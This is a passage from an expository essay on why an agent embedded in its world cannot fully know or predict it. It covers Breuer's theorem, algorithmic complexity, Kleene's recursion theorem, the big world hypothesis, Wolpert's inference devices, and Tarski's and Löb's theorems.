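The theorem uses two maps between the whole system and the measuring apparatus inside it. The restriction map takes each state of the system to the state of the apparatus within it. For the row of lamps, this means ignoring everything except lamps 1 to 3. The inference map goes the other way, from an apparatus state to the set of system states that the observer may infer from it. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010), which adopts Breuer's approach, notes that this inference can be ambiguous. For instance, after the three-lamp agent has copied lamps 4 to 6, it can at best narrow the system down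 to 16 possible states.

Breuer's result needs the observer to be a *proper part* of the system, as *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) puts it. Formally, the system must have at least two different states in which the apparatus is in the same state. The inferences also have to be consistent, so that the observer never infers a system state in which the apparatus would be in some state other than its actual one. The proof can then be reconstructed in four steps:

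1. Take two system states, s and t, that differ only outside the apparatus. Call the apparatus state they share a.
2. To distinguish s from t, the observer needs an apparatus state from which it may infer s but not t, and an apparatus state from which it may infer t but not s.
3. By consistency, an observer may infer s only from the apparatus state that s contains, which is a. It may infer t only from the apparatus state that t contains, which is also a.
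4. So the observer would have to include t among its inferences from a and also exclude it, which is impossible.

The proof uses no law of motion and compares states at a single time, so it holds whether the system develops deterministically or by chance. It also holds for both classical and quantum states, provided that a state of the whole determines a state of the part. For classical systems the result is easy to accept. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes it to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole.

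The quantum case is stranger. Suppose an apparatus and an outside particle each have two basic states, 0 and 1, and consider two joint states:

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2

The two joint states differ only in a sign, and in both of them the apparatus on its own is in the same state, an even mixture of 0 and 1. The difference is still physical, because someone outside who makes a suitable measurement on both objects gets results that always agree for one joint state and always disagree for the other. The states differ in how the apparatus and the particle are correlated, which cannot be seen in the apparatus alone. Physicists call such correlations EPR correlations, after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Breuer derives as a corollary that observers cannot measure the EPR correlations between themselves and an outside system.

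In *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, Breuer (1996) applied the result to interference terms, which distinguish a superposition from an ordinary mixture of alternatives in a quantum description. An apparatus cannot determine whether the statistical state of the joint system that includes it has such terms, and it may systematically mistake a state that has them for one that lacks them. The theorem does not automatically apply to every pair of quantum states. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse*, Breuer held that in individual rather than statistical cases, the two alternatives leave the observer in different states. The theorem's condition then fails, and the observer can tell the alternatives apart from inside.

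Breuer's theorem also does not apply to the world of repeating lamps, because that world does not meet that condition. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* describes the theorem as the claim that any nontrivial system and observer have at least one pair of indistinguishable states. This is plausible if we count every combination of states that the parts could have, but it fails if we count only those the laws allow and the laws tie the outside tightly enough to the observer. The theorem needs a weaker premise than the counting argument, since one indistinguishable pair is enough, but the premise is still about which states are possible.

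His conclusion is correspondingly weak in one respect, because an observer that cannot distinguish *all* states may still be able to identify some of them. If the agent's three lamps are all on only when the other seven are also on, an agent with all three lamps on has a complete description of the world. The theorem implies only that some other agent state is compatible with more than one state of the world.

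Breuer's theorem is about the world's present state, so it allows an agent to have a complete record of a past state. Suppose that yesterday the lamps could have been in only eight states, that the agent's three lamps record which one it was, and that the other seven lamps have since been reset at random. The agent then has a complete description of yesterday's world but knows nothing about the outside lamps today. If the laws were deterministic instead, the agent could calculate today's state from its record. This would not be a counterexample to the theorem, because each of yesterday's eight states would lead to exactly one state today, each containing a different record, so no two possible states would differ only outside the agent.

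An embedded agent that is in the same physical state in s and t would do the same thing next in response to the same input, so it could not tell s from t even if its beliefs were true in both. This answers the objection that an observation is more than a physical state of an apparatus, since what a state means may depend on things outside it. On Putnam's account of reference, the same brain state could express different thoughts in two different worlds, and both thoughts could be true, so the agent might be right in both s and t.

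Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, identifies a state with the collection of properties that are actual in it, and concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. This result concerns the observer alone and goes further than the lamp example. An agent's state trivially fixes itself, but the agent has to observe that state with some part of itself, and that part may not be able to register the whole.

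### Short descriptions of large worlds

A short program can describe an enormous world. In the Game of Life, the rule and the starting pattern might fit into a few hundred bits. Together with the number of steps since the start, they determine the current colour of every cell in the grid. Thirty bits are enough to count past a billion steps. An agent far smaller than the grid could store all this, and the description would cover the agent too, since the agent is a pattern in the grid.

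The *algorithmic complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then stops. A string can be compressed if that program is much shorter than the string, but most strings have no such program. There are only 127 binary strings with fewer than seven digits, so in any language fewer than one in eight of the 1,024 lamp states can have a description that short. In a world of a million lamps, fewer than one state in a million has a description that saves more than twenty bits.

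Compression works only for the small minority of possible worlds that have short descriptions, so it does not get around the counting argument. Our own world may be one of them if its laws are simple and it began in a simple state. But if some events happen by chance, a complete description must also record their outcomes, so it keeps growing.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent might have a short, correct description of its world and still be unable to work out most of the consequences. In their terms, it would be empirically certain which universe it is in but logically uncertain of most of what follows.

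The Game of Life shows why the consequences are hard to work out. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Its colour a thousand steps ahead can depend on any cell in a square 2,001 cells wide, which contains about four million cells. An agent without enough memory to store the square could still calculate one cell's colour by working backwards. It would look up the nine cells that determined that colour, then the nine that determined each of those, and so on, storing only its place in the calculation. But tracing one cell back ten steps takes about 3.5 billion look-ups, and twenty steps take more than 10¹⁹.

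An agent can therefore make up for a lack of memory by taking more time, but the grid keeps changing while it calculates. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that an agent simulated by its environment may need several steps of the environment for each step of its own, so it may fall behind even on easy calculations. Such an agent has a complete description of the grid but can work out very few of its consequences in time. Wolpert's theorems limit prediction even for agents with unlimited calculating speed. How an agent should reason about consequences it has not worked out is a separate problem.

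### Programs that contain their own description

A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 seems to refute the claim that an agent can't fit inside its own head. Kleene's recursion theorem implies that a program can obtain a complete copy of its own code and calculate with it. The trick also works in English:

Copy out these words, then copy them again in quotation marks: "Copy out these words, then copy them again in quotation marks:"

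Applying the instruction to the quoted words produces the whole text, including the quotation. The quotation does not have to contain a smaller quotation of itself, and so on forever, because it serves both as the text to be copied and as a description of the instruction that does the copying.

A program can refer to its own source code through a technique called quining. Demski and Garrabrant use it in an example where an agent and its universe are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's source code. The agent searches for proofs about what the universe will do if the agent takes a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. The agent's difficulty does not come from a lack of room for a self-description.

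An agent can store a complete copy of its own code, because the code is a single text that stays the same while the program runs. But the code is only part of the agent. The agent's memory changes constantly and could have any of a huge number of contents. A computer can keep its complete wiring diagram on its own disk, but if the disk could contain anything, one part of it cannot hold a complete record of the whole disk's current contents. That part has fewer possible states than the whole disk, so it cannot hold a different record for each state the disk could be in. Writing the record would also change the contents being recorded.

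Kleene's theorem therefore shows that Demski and Garrabrant's slogan is too strong as a claim about an agent's design. The slogan does hold for the agent's complete state at a given moment whenever the agent keeps its model in one part of itself and the rest can vary independently of that part.

### Infinite worlds

The counting argument also assumes that the agent has a finite number of states. In infinite structures, a part can have as many elements as the whole. For example, doubling pairs each whole number with a different even number, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, even though only some whole numbers are even.

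An infinite agent can have a perfect model of a world that contains it. Imagine an endless row of lamps, numbered from 1, in which the even-numbered lamps are the agent. Lamp 2 copies lamp 1, lamp 4 copies lamp 2, lamp 6 copies lamp 3, and so on, with each even lamp copying the one with half its number. The even lamps then show the whole row, including themselves. A finite agent can do this only if the world has no more possible states than the agent does. Here the odd lamps may be on or off in any combination, so the world has infinitely many possible states, and the agent's state is different in each one.

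Breuer's theorem is unaffected because it does not depend on counting. If the lamps did not copy one another, two rows could differ only in lamp 1, and the even lamps would be the same in both. The agent has a perfect picture because the lamps copy one another. The infinite number of lamps only lets the rest of the world vary without limit.

In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) uses a general version of Cantor's theorem, which also holds for infinite sets, to argue that a system with more than one property cannot express all its own properties. Suppose each state of a system expresses some property that its states might have. Now take the property that a state has exactly when it lacks the property it expresses. No state can express this property, because that state would have it exactly when it did not. The states of an eight-state agent might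 have any of 2⁸ = 256 properties, and the agent could express at most eight of them. The argument does not refute the example of the even lamps, because an agent can match every state of the world without having a separate state for every property.

### The big world hypothesis

Real agents have limited memories, whether or not the world is infinite. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is bigger than the agent. An agent smaller than its world may be unable to learn the best fixed way of acting, and does better to keep revising an approximate solution as its circumstances change. Researchers who formalized this idea often imposed a limit on the agent's memory, computation or energy use. In *The World Is Bigger!* (December 2025), Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive the limit from the agent's place in its environment.

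A *universal-local environment* is a collection of infinitely many cells, each containing one of a finite number of symbols, with only finitely many cells non-blank at any time. It is universal because its dynamics can simulate any algorithm, including an agent's, and local because every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life has both properties. The embedded automaton that represents the agent occupies some of these cells. One function updates its internal state and another determines its output.

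Since the internal state occupies finitely many cells, the automaton is a finite-state machine. An automaton with eight internal states and an unchanging input must repeat a state within eight steps, so it cannot produce a pattern that repeats only every nine steps.

This limits what an automaton can do, and a counting argument shows that what it can know is also limited. If every state of the grid is possible, at least one internal state must be compatible with infinitely many of them. If the starting grid and the number of steps are fixed, only one state is possible, and the exception for lawful worlds applies again. An automaton could behave in more complicated ways by writing notes on the grid and reading them back. But the notes would be part of the environment, which could alter them, and the automaton could use only as much of them at once as its internal state could hold.

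Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call *interactivity*. Writing b for the sequence of an agent's inputs and outputs and K for algorithmic complexity,

interactivity = K(future b) − K(future b, given past b)

An agent has high interactivity when its future behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past. An agent that always does the same thing has low interactivity because its future behaviour is simple, and so does an agent that acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its complicated future. According to the paper's first theorem, the highest interactivity an agent can reach is between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant.

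The proof of the upper limit assumes that an agent's behaviour cannot be more complex than the agent, since the agent generates it. This seems unjustified for an agent with outside input, because "behaviour" here includes the inputs, and the environment could give a very simple automaton a very complex sequence. The assumption is safer for an agent that observes only its own actions, which is the case the paper tests.

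No general method can calculate algorithmic complexity. An exhaustive search could calculate it for a finite automaton, but would need more resources than the automaton has, so an agent cannot calculate its own interactivity exactly. Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors as a substitute. They simulate the agent ten steps into the future and compare the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a copy that has stopped learning. The agent tries to maximise the difference, so it looks for behaviour that it cannot yet predict but could learn to predict. If its predictor stops learning, the difference is zero.

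In the experiments, each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent observed only its previous action. A neural network with up to four layers chose the actions, and a linear predictor forecast them. Nonlinear networks with the common ReLU activation could not sustain their interactivity and produced actions with no predictable structure. Linear networks sustained it by producing slowly changing waves that the predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. Adding width to the linear networks helped a little, and adding depth helped a lot but also made their scores oscillate more.

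Lewandowski and colleagues caution that their training method can be unstable in deep networks, which may partly explain why the nonlinear ones did badly. The experiments also provide little evidence about how much an agent can learn about its surroundings, because these agents had none. Even though each agent fully controlled everything it would observe, its capacity limited how complicated a future it could learn to predict.

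## Why no agent can answer every question about its own world

Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who wants to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction. The construction team will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. If the road can pass a hill on the north or south side, the team will choose whichever side the map doesn't show, so any map she draws will be wrong.

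The map-maker's difficulty is that her map is part of the world it depicts, so drawing a different map produces a different road. She has this difficulty even though there is enough room for the map, since there are only two routes to choose between. She would still have it even if she had all the evidence she could want, including exact knowledge of how the team will respond to each map. Demski and Garrabrant compare her position to the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true.

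She could still keep an accurate private record. The team reacts only to the published map, so she can publish "north", write "south" in her notes, and be right. A dualistic agent can always do something similar, because its beliefs are outside its environment. If AIXI's actions included publishing maps and its environment always built the road opposite to the map, AIXI could never publish a true map, but it could still believe the truth about the road. An embedded agent's beliefs and private notes are physical parts of its world. The road may not depend on them, but other facts do, and someone can ask about those facts too.

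Another possible solution is to randomise. Two people playing rock-paper-scissors are in the map-maker's position if both want to win and each can predict the other better than chance. Game theorists resolve this by having each player choose each move with probability 1/3, so that both can have correct beliefs about how the other plays. The map-maker could publish a map that gives the two routes equal probability. She would be right if the team tossed a coin after seeing it, but wrong if the team always went north after seeing such a map. Even when randomising works, she can give only the correct odds of each route, not which one the team will take.

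### Inference devices

The road-map example relies on a construction team that wants to make the map wrong. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved that the limit holds without such an opponent. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts from a structure that observation, prediction and memory share. In each, an agent considers a yes-or-no question about some event and gives an answer. The event happens after the answer in prediction, between the question and the answer in observation, and before both in memory.

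Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version of the theory, which has four ingredients:

- *U* is the set of possible histories of the universe. Each member *u* is one complete history, across all of time, that the laws of physics allow.
- *X* is the *setup function*. X(u) is the way the agent is set up in history u, which includes the question it is considering and the state of any instrument or program it will use.
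- *Y* is the *conclusion function*. Y(u) is the agent's answer in history u, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history.
- *Γ* (gamma) is whatever the agent wants to know about, such as whether the sky over London is cloudy at noon. Γ(u) is its actual value in history u, and it must have at least two possible values.

An *inference device* is a pair of functions (X, Y) of the universe's history, where X gives the question an agent asks and Y gives its answer. The agent is part of the universe, so the full history determines both.

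A device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

For each possible value, some setup of the device must guarantee a correct answer to the question "Is this the value?" The device need not be reliable in its other setups.

Wolpert illustrates the definition with a universe that has only three possible histories. We can take Γ = 1 to mean a clear sky and Γ = 2 to mean a cloudy one.

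| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Actual value Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 ("yes") | 1 (clear) |
| b | 2 | −1 ("no") | 1 (clear) |
| c | 1 | −1 ("no") | 2 (cloudy) |

Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c and guarantees a correct answer to "Is the sky clear?" In history a the sky is clear and the device answers "yes", and in history c the sky is cloudy and the device answers "no". Setup 2 occurs only in history b and guarantees a correct answer to "Is the sky cloudy?", since the sky there is clear and the device answers "no". Each of the two values has a suitable setup, so the device weakly infers the state of the sky.

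In setup 1 the device works like an ordinary observer, because its answer varies with the sky. In setup 2 it could be a machine that always answers "no", and it would still be right because the laws of this small universe allow setup 2 only under a clear sky. The device still meets the definition, so weak inference is a very undemanding standard. This helps in proving impossibility, because a device that fails this standard also fails any stricter one.

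### Asking a device about its own answer

Wolpert's first theorem is that, for every inference device, there is something it does not weakly infer. One example is the device's own answer, Y. To weakly infer Y, the device would need one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer 'yes'?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer 'no'?" The second setup is impossible, because both "yes" and "no" would be incorrect answers to that question.

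If the device is asked "Is your answer 'yes'?", it is right whichever answer it gives. If it answers "yes", its answer is "yes", and if it answers "no", its answer is not "yes". But if it is asked "Is your answer 'no'?", it is wrong in every history and every setup. If it answers "yes", its answer is not "no", so it should have said "no". If it answers "no", its answer is "no", so it should have said "yes".

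Deciding on an answer in advance does not help. Someone who has resolved to say "yes" may know that she will say it, but "yes" is still the wrong reply to "Is your answer 'no'?" If she refuses to reply, a bystander could truthfully say that her answer is not "no", but she has not answered the question. In Alston's terms, silence could keep her infallible but would prevent her from being omniscient, and guaranteed answers require both.

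This proof requires much less than the arguments about size. Suppose a world consists of ten lamps, and five of them form an agent that has copied the other five. The agent then has a complete description of its world. If it answers with lamp 1, which is on for "yes" and off for "no", it cannot correctly answer "Is lamp 1 off?", even though its own state fixes the answer. A complete description of the world therefore does not guarantee correct answers to every question about it. The proof also needs only two possible histories, one in which the agent answers "yes" and one in which it answers "no", whereas Breuer's theorem requires two possible states of the world that differ only outside the observer.

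In a deterministic universe, a question about the future can raise the same problem as asking a device about its own answer, even if the question never mentions the device. This matters because asking a device about its own answer may seem unfair when the aim was to learn about the world. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now usually called Laplace's demon, that knows every force and the position of everything in nature and can calculate the whole future from them. Suppose the demon is part of the universe and gives its answers at 11 a.m. Let G be the set of all possible 11 a.m. states of the universe in which the demon is answering "yes". The laws of physics turn each of these states into a particular state at noon. Let H be the set of those noon states. Now ask the demon early in the morning, "Will the universe be outside H at noon?"

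If the demon answers "yes", the universe is in one of the states in G at 11 a.m., so it will be in H at noon and the answer is wrong. If the demon answers "no", the universe is not in G at 11 a.m. Assuming the laws never lead from different states to the same state, it will be outside H at noon, so this answer is also wrong. H is a set of arrangements of particles, and someone could in principle specify it without referring to the demon.

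More computing power would not help the demon. Wolpert points out that the theorem also applies to devices that can solve problems no ordinary computer can, and to devices that can send signals faster than light. It does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any particular laws of physics, and it holds in a finite, classical universe. Even if its program contained the correct answer, the demon would be certain to give the wrong one. Suppose someone gives the demon a note that correctly predicts where the universe will be at noon. If the note places the universe in H, the demon will answer "yes" despite the note, and if it places the universe outside H, the demon will answer "no".

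The result holds regardless of when the event takes place, because the definition of weak inference does not refer to time. If H is a set of *past* states that lead the demon to answer "yes", the question is about history, and the demon cannot answer that correctly either. Therefore, no device for predicting, observing or remembering can be both infallible and general-purpose.

Adding more of Laplace's demons would not make every question answerable, even if each new demon could answer questions the others couldn't and an overseer passed each question to a demon that could handle it. The demons and overseer would together form a single inference device, and that device could not correctly answer some question about its own answer.

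The theorem allows a different device to answer the question. A bystander can report whether the demon said "yes", and so can the demon itself an hour later, since Wolpert treats the same computer at two different times as two devices. Similarly, the map-maker can be right in the note she keeps in her drawer, because it is a separate answer from her published map and the road depends only on the published one.

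### Popper and MacKay on predicting oneself

Philosophers made similar arguments about self-prediction long before Wolpert. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world of classical physics, a predicting machine could not predict all of its own future states, partly because its information about itself goes out of date while the machine processes it. In 1960 Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, argued that a person need not unconditionally accept any prediction of her choice, however complete the science behind it. Believing the prediction would change the brain it describes, so the prediction might be correct only if she does not believe it. A prediction adjusted to allow for her belief might be correct only if she does believe it.

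Wolpert acknowledges that others had reached similar conclusions, but says their arguments were informal and applied only to prediction. He also rejects the claim that a prediction cannot account for the effect of someone learning it, because engineers who design control systems routinely allow for such effects.

A prediction can sometimes be correct even when publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose that 900 drivers would use a bridge tomorrow if nobody issued a forecast, and that one driver stays at home for every two cars in the forecast. A forecast of 900 cars would bring only 450, but a forecast of 600 would keep 300 drivers at home and be exactly right. The forecaster can find this number because traffic changes gradually with the forecast, so at some point the two are equal. The road example has no such point because there are only two possible maps, and each one leads to the opposite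 route. The question about a device's own "no" has the same structure, except that logic, rather than a construction team, makes each answer wrong.

### Two devices that infer each other

The first theorem's unanswerable question is constructed specifically for each device. Wolpert's second theorem concerns a more ordinary task, in which two agents each try to work out what the other will say. Here, one device infers another if it weakly infers the other's answer. The theorem is that no two devices can infer each other if their setups are independent in a sense explained below.

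Call the devices Alice and Bob. If Alice infers Bob, she has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does Bob answer 'no'?" If Bob infers Alice, he has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Does Alice answer 'yes'?" Suppose that they face these questions in the same history. There are four possible pairs of answers:

| Alice on "Does Bob answer 'no'?" | Bob on "Does Alice answer 'yes'?" | Who is wrong |
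|---|---|---|
| "yes" | "yes" | Alice, because Bob answers "yes" |
| "yes" | "no" | Bob, because Alice answers "yes" |
| "no" | "yes" | Bob, because Alice answers "no" |
| "no" | "no" | Alice, because Bob answers "no" |

Alice is right exactly when the two answers differ, and Bob is right exactly when they are the same, so one of them is wrong and the other right each time. At least one of the supposed guarantees must therefore be false.

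This proof requires a history in which Alice and Bob face these two questions together. Wolpert calls two devices, such as Alice and Bob, *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

Without this condition, two devices can infer each other perfectly. Suppose a quizmaster always asks Alice and Bob the same question about each other. When both are asked whether the other answers "yes", the laws of their world make them give the same answer, so both are right. When both are asked whether the other answers "no", the laws make them give different answers, so both are right again. The quizmaster never asks the combination of questions in the table.

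Wolpert also gives a geometrical example using a rectangular grid, in which each cell is one possible history. Every cell contains a purple particle and a yellow particle, each with spin up or down. The purple device's setup is the row, and its answer is the purple particle's spin. The yellow device's setup is the column, and its answer is the yellow particle's spin. The devices are distinguishable because every row crosses every column.

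The purple device can infer the yellow one only if the grid has a row in which the two spins match in every cell and another row in which they are opposite in every cell. The yellow device can infer the purple one only if the grid has a column of matching spins and a column of opposite spins. But a row of opposite spins would cross a column of matching spins in some cell, where the spins would have to be both opposite and matching. So at most one of the two devices can infer the other, whatever the size of the grid or the arrangement of the spins.

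The theorem does allow Alice to infer Bob, provided that he cannot infer her. In any group of devices that are distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. Wolpert jokes that his results together amount to a "monotheism theorem". He loosely interprets distinguishability as a form of free will, because no device's setup restricts another's.

Three devices can infer each other in a circle although every pair of them is distinguishable. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have a switch. When a person's switch is at 0, the laws of their world make that person's answer match the next person's, and when it is at 1, they make it the opposite. Each person can then answer both questions about the next one correctly. Going round the circle must lead back to the starting answer, so an even number of switches must be at 1. Any two people can set their switches as they like, but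 this fixes the third. If all three could choose freely, they could set an odd number of switches to 1, and then they could not all be right.

Wolpert also proves a limit on which questions a device can ask. He calls a device self-aware if it keeps track of the question it is answering. If such a device can consider ten questions and might answer yes or no to each, 20 combinations of question and answer might occur. To ask about each combination whether it is the one that occurs, the device would need 20 questions. It has only ten, so it cannot ask about some facts of its own activity. Two devices cannot avoid this limit by examining each other, because each would need at least twice as many questions as the other. The limit does not apply to a device with an infinite list of questions, just as the counting argument about memory does not apply to an agent with infinitely many lamps.

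### What probability changes

Weak inference requires a device's answers to be guaranteed correct. To cover devices that only have to be right most of the time, Wolpert assigns a probability to each history and defines a device's *accuracy*. For each question of the form "Is γ the value of Γ?", the device's score is its probability of being right minus its probability of being wrong, in the setup where it does best. Its accuracy is its average score over all the questions. A device that is always right has an accuracy of 1, one that does no better than tossing a coin has an accuracy of 0, and one that is right three times out of four on every question has an accuracy of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

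The probabilities of the histories make no difference to a device's average score for inferences about itself. When asked whether its answer is "yes", the device is always right and scores 1. When asked whether its answer is "no", it is always wrong and scores −1, so its average is 0.

The theorem about two devices, however, places almost no limit on accuracy. Wolpert gives an example in which two distinguishable devices infer each other with an accuracy as close to 1 as we like. In one version, there is a 0.94 probability that Alice and Bob are both asked whether the other answers "yes". They then give the same answer, so both are right. The other three pairings of questions have a probability of 0.02 each, and in all of them the answers differ. Alice is always right when asked whether Bob answers "no", and right in 94 cases out of 96 when asked whether he answers "yes". Her accuracy is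 about 0.98, and so is Bob's.

Every pairing of questions can still occur in this example, so the devices are distinguishable and neither infers the other with certainty. But the pairings that force one of them to make a mistake are rare. As we make these pairings rarer, both accuracies approach 1 and the theorem becomes, in Wolpert's words, "barely true".

He obtains a stricter limit by requiring the setups to be statistically independent, so that learning how Alice is set up provides no information about how Bob is set up. If each device also has exactly two setups, and each setup has a probability of one-half, then

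Alice's accuracy × Bob's accuracy ≤ 1/4.

For instance, both can have an accuracy of 1/2 if each is always right on one question and right half the time on the other. Wolpert's expressions for the two accuracies also imply the slightly stronger limit that the accuracies cannot add up to more than 1. So if Alice is always right about Bob, Bob can do no better than chance about Alice.

The limit of 1/4 depends on even odds as well as independence. Suppose that Alice and Bob each face the question about "yes" 99 per cent of the time, independently of each other, and that their answers match only when both face it. Wolpert's general formula then gives each of them an accuracy of 0.99, and the product is about 0.98. In two of the four possible pairings of questions, Alice or Bob must make a mistake, and with even odds those pairings occur half the time.

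Wolpert finds it intriguing that a limit on the product of two accuracies has the same form as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The resemblance is shallow so far, because his framework has no measure of distance or time, and he says one cannot state a counterpart of Heisenberg's principle without them.

### What an agent can still find out

These theorems allow an agent to know almost everything that people normally want to know. Each device has some question it cannot answer, but the proof produces only questions whose answers depend on the device's own answer. It gives no reason to doubt that an astronomer can work out where Mars will be next year, since Mars does not move in response to her calculations. The weather may be unpredictable because small disturbances grow quickly and nobody can measure all of them, but that is a different kind of limit. Wolpert writes that the limits he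 proves are unavoidable but often irrelevant, because we usually want a device to infer a particular set of things.

The theorems are more relevant to forecasts that affect what they forecast, such as an election prediction that influences voters. Even then, the forecast has to make the predicted outcome less likely. If hearing that a candidate will win makes people more likely to vote for her, the prediction becomes easier to get right.

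Wolpert also proves that if the universe has at least three possible histories, then for anything one might want to infer, some device can infer it. But the device in his proof answers "no" in every setup it relies on, and each of those setups occurs only in histories where "no" is correct, like setup 2 in the table of three histories. The existence of such a device is therefore little evidence that any real agent could find out the fact in question.

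In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said the idea that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it "always seemed pretty obvious to me". He doubted that Laplace would have disagreed, but thought it often useful to spell out the assumptions behind such an idea. The proof about a device's own answer is very short, and Wolpert describes his proofs as variants of old paradoxes. Tarski's theorem about truth in formal languages has a similar source. The theorem about two devices is less obvious, particularly the role of independent setups.

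The same article reports physicist Philippe Binder's view that, because of Wolpert's result, those looking for unified laws of physics can hope only for a "theory of almost everything". This view seems to confuse knowing the laws with answering every question about what happens under them. Wolpert's theorem is compatible with Laplace's demon knowing all the laws and the exact state of the universe, but even with that knowledge the demon has no guarantee of answering every question correctly.

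A more serious objection is that weak inference is not knowledge. Wolpert wants a definition of knowledge under which a rock on the moon knows nothing. In the standard logic of knowledge, a theorist can describe the rock's temperature so that the rock "knows" whether it is in sunlight, and Wolpert objects that a rock cannot answer questions. But a similar choice of description can satisfy his own definition.

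Suppose a hallway camera photographs a man at noon. Let Γ be how tired he is, on a scale from 0 to 9, and suppose a good doctor could always tell this from the picture. Let X be the last digit of the brightness recorded at one corner of the picture, and treat each digit as a question, so that 7 means "Is his tiredness 7?" Let Y be "yes" if that digit equals the number the doctor would give, and "no" otherwise. If every digit can occur, the camera weakly infers how tired the man is, because for each question there is a value of X at which Y is always the correct answer. But the camera has only stored a picture, and the doctor's skill is in the definition of Y, which the theorist wrote down from outside the universe.

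Weak inference is therefore not sufficient for knowledge. Wolpert concedes that his definition is very unrestrictive and credits a device even when it is right by accident. He also develops a stronger version of the theory to deal with knowledge. The objection leaves the impossibility theorems intact. If weak inference is necessary for knowing the value of something, then a device that cannot weakly infer that value cannot know it either. Cameras, doctors and demons all fail to infer their own answers, however generously we define X and Y. But the objection does count against using the theory to identify what a given machine knows, because the theory would attribute knowledge to many machines that only record.

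Weak inference is also probably not necessary for knowledge in the ordinary sense. It requires a device to be right in *every* possible history with a given setup, and hardly anything people claim to know meets that standard. On an externalist view, Alice can know that Bob will answer "yes" if she reliably judges what he will say and is right this time, even if she is wrong in some other possible histories. Bob can know what Alice will answer in the same way. In the example with accuracies of 0.98, each is almost always right about the other, so reliabilists could allow that both often have knowledge. However, Alice and Bob cannot both be guaranteed to be right if someone can set them up independently.

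## Judging the truth of one's own beliefs

If Emmy believes that it rained last night, her belief is a state of her brain and therefore a fact about her world. Whether the belief is true is also a fact about her world, since it depends on her brain and on last night's weather, so a full account of that world would have to include which of her beliefs are true. Wolpert found that for each inference device there is a specific question about itself that it cannot answer correctly. Emmy might want something more general, such as a word "true" that she can apply to any of her beliefs, or a proof that her reasoning leads only to true conclusions. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit how much of this she can have.

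### Tarski's theorem

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski published a paper in 1933 on the criteria that a definition of "true sentence" should meet, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*. His main requirement was that "It rained last night" should count as true if and only if it rained last night, and likewise for every other sentence. If 'φ' is the name of the sentence φ, this means

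True('φ') ⇔ φ, for every sentence φ of the language.

Tarski's undefinability theorem shows that if a language can express basic arithmetic, none of its predicates applies to exactly its true sentences. Arithmetic matters because we can give every sentence a code number, so statements about numbers can serve as statements about sentences.

The proof uses the liar sentence. The trick that lets a program contain its own description also lets us build, for any predicate, a sentence that applies the predicate to itself. Suppose the language had a predicate True that met the requirement. Then it would also have a sentence G for which

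G ⇔ not True('G').

The requirement gives True('G') ⇔ G. Together, the two equivalences imply that True('G') holds if and only if it does not, so no such predicate exists.

Emmy can still believe that it rained, and she can define truth for a limited set of sentences, such as those about the weather. But she cannot have a single truth predicate that works for every sentence of her language, including those that contain the predicate.

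Tarski's remedy, in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944), was to distinguish an object language from a metalanguage in which we say which sentences of the object language are true. The metalanguage has true sentences of its own, and we need a further metalanguage to say which they are, and so on. However many metalanguages an agent adds, it has no truth predicate for the beliefs it expresses in the highest one.

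Another response is that the liar sentence is neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) contains two objections. The language still cannot express which sentences lack a truth value, and many ordinary statements about the agent itself may lack one too.

### Löb's theorem

An agent that reasons by formal proof can at least make statements about what it can prove, because a proof is a finite string of symbols that a program can check. For any sentence P, it can therefore state, "If I can prove P, then P is true." If it could prove every statement of this form, it would establish that its own reasoning is sound.

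Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. Demski and Garrabrant write it as

□(□P → P) → □P,

where □ means "it is provable that". If a reasoner can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. Now let P be "0 = 1". A reasoner that proves "If I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" can also prove that 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. A consistent reasoner therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can vouch for its proofs of P only if it can prove P anyway, and then the extra assurance is worthless.

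The proof of Löb's theorem resembles the liar argument. Assume that the reasoner proves "If P is provable, then P."

1. There is a sentence S that is equivalent to "If S is provable, then P."
2. The reasoner can see that a proof of S would lead to a proof of P. Such a proof would establish "If S is provable, then P", and checking it would establish that S is provable. P follows from these two.
3. So the reasoner proves "If S is provable, then P is provable." With the assumption, this gives "If S is provable, then P."
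4. This is equivalent to S, so the reasoner has now proved S. By checking its own proof, it learns that S is provable, and P follows.

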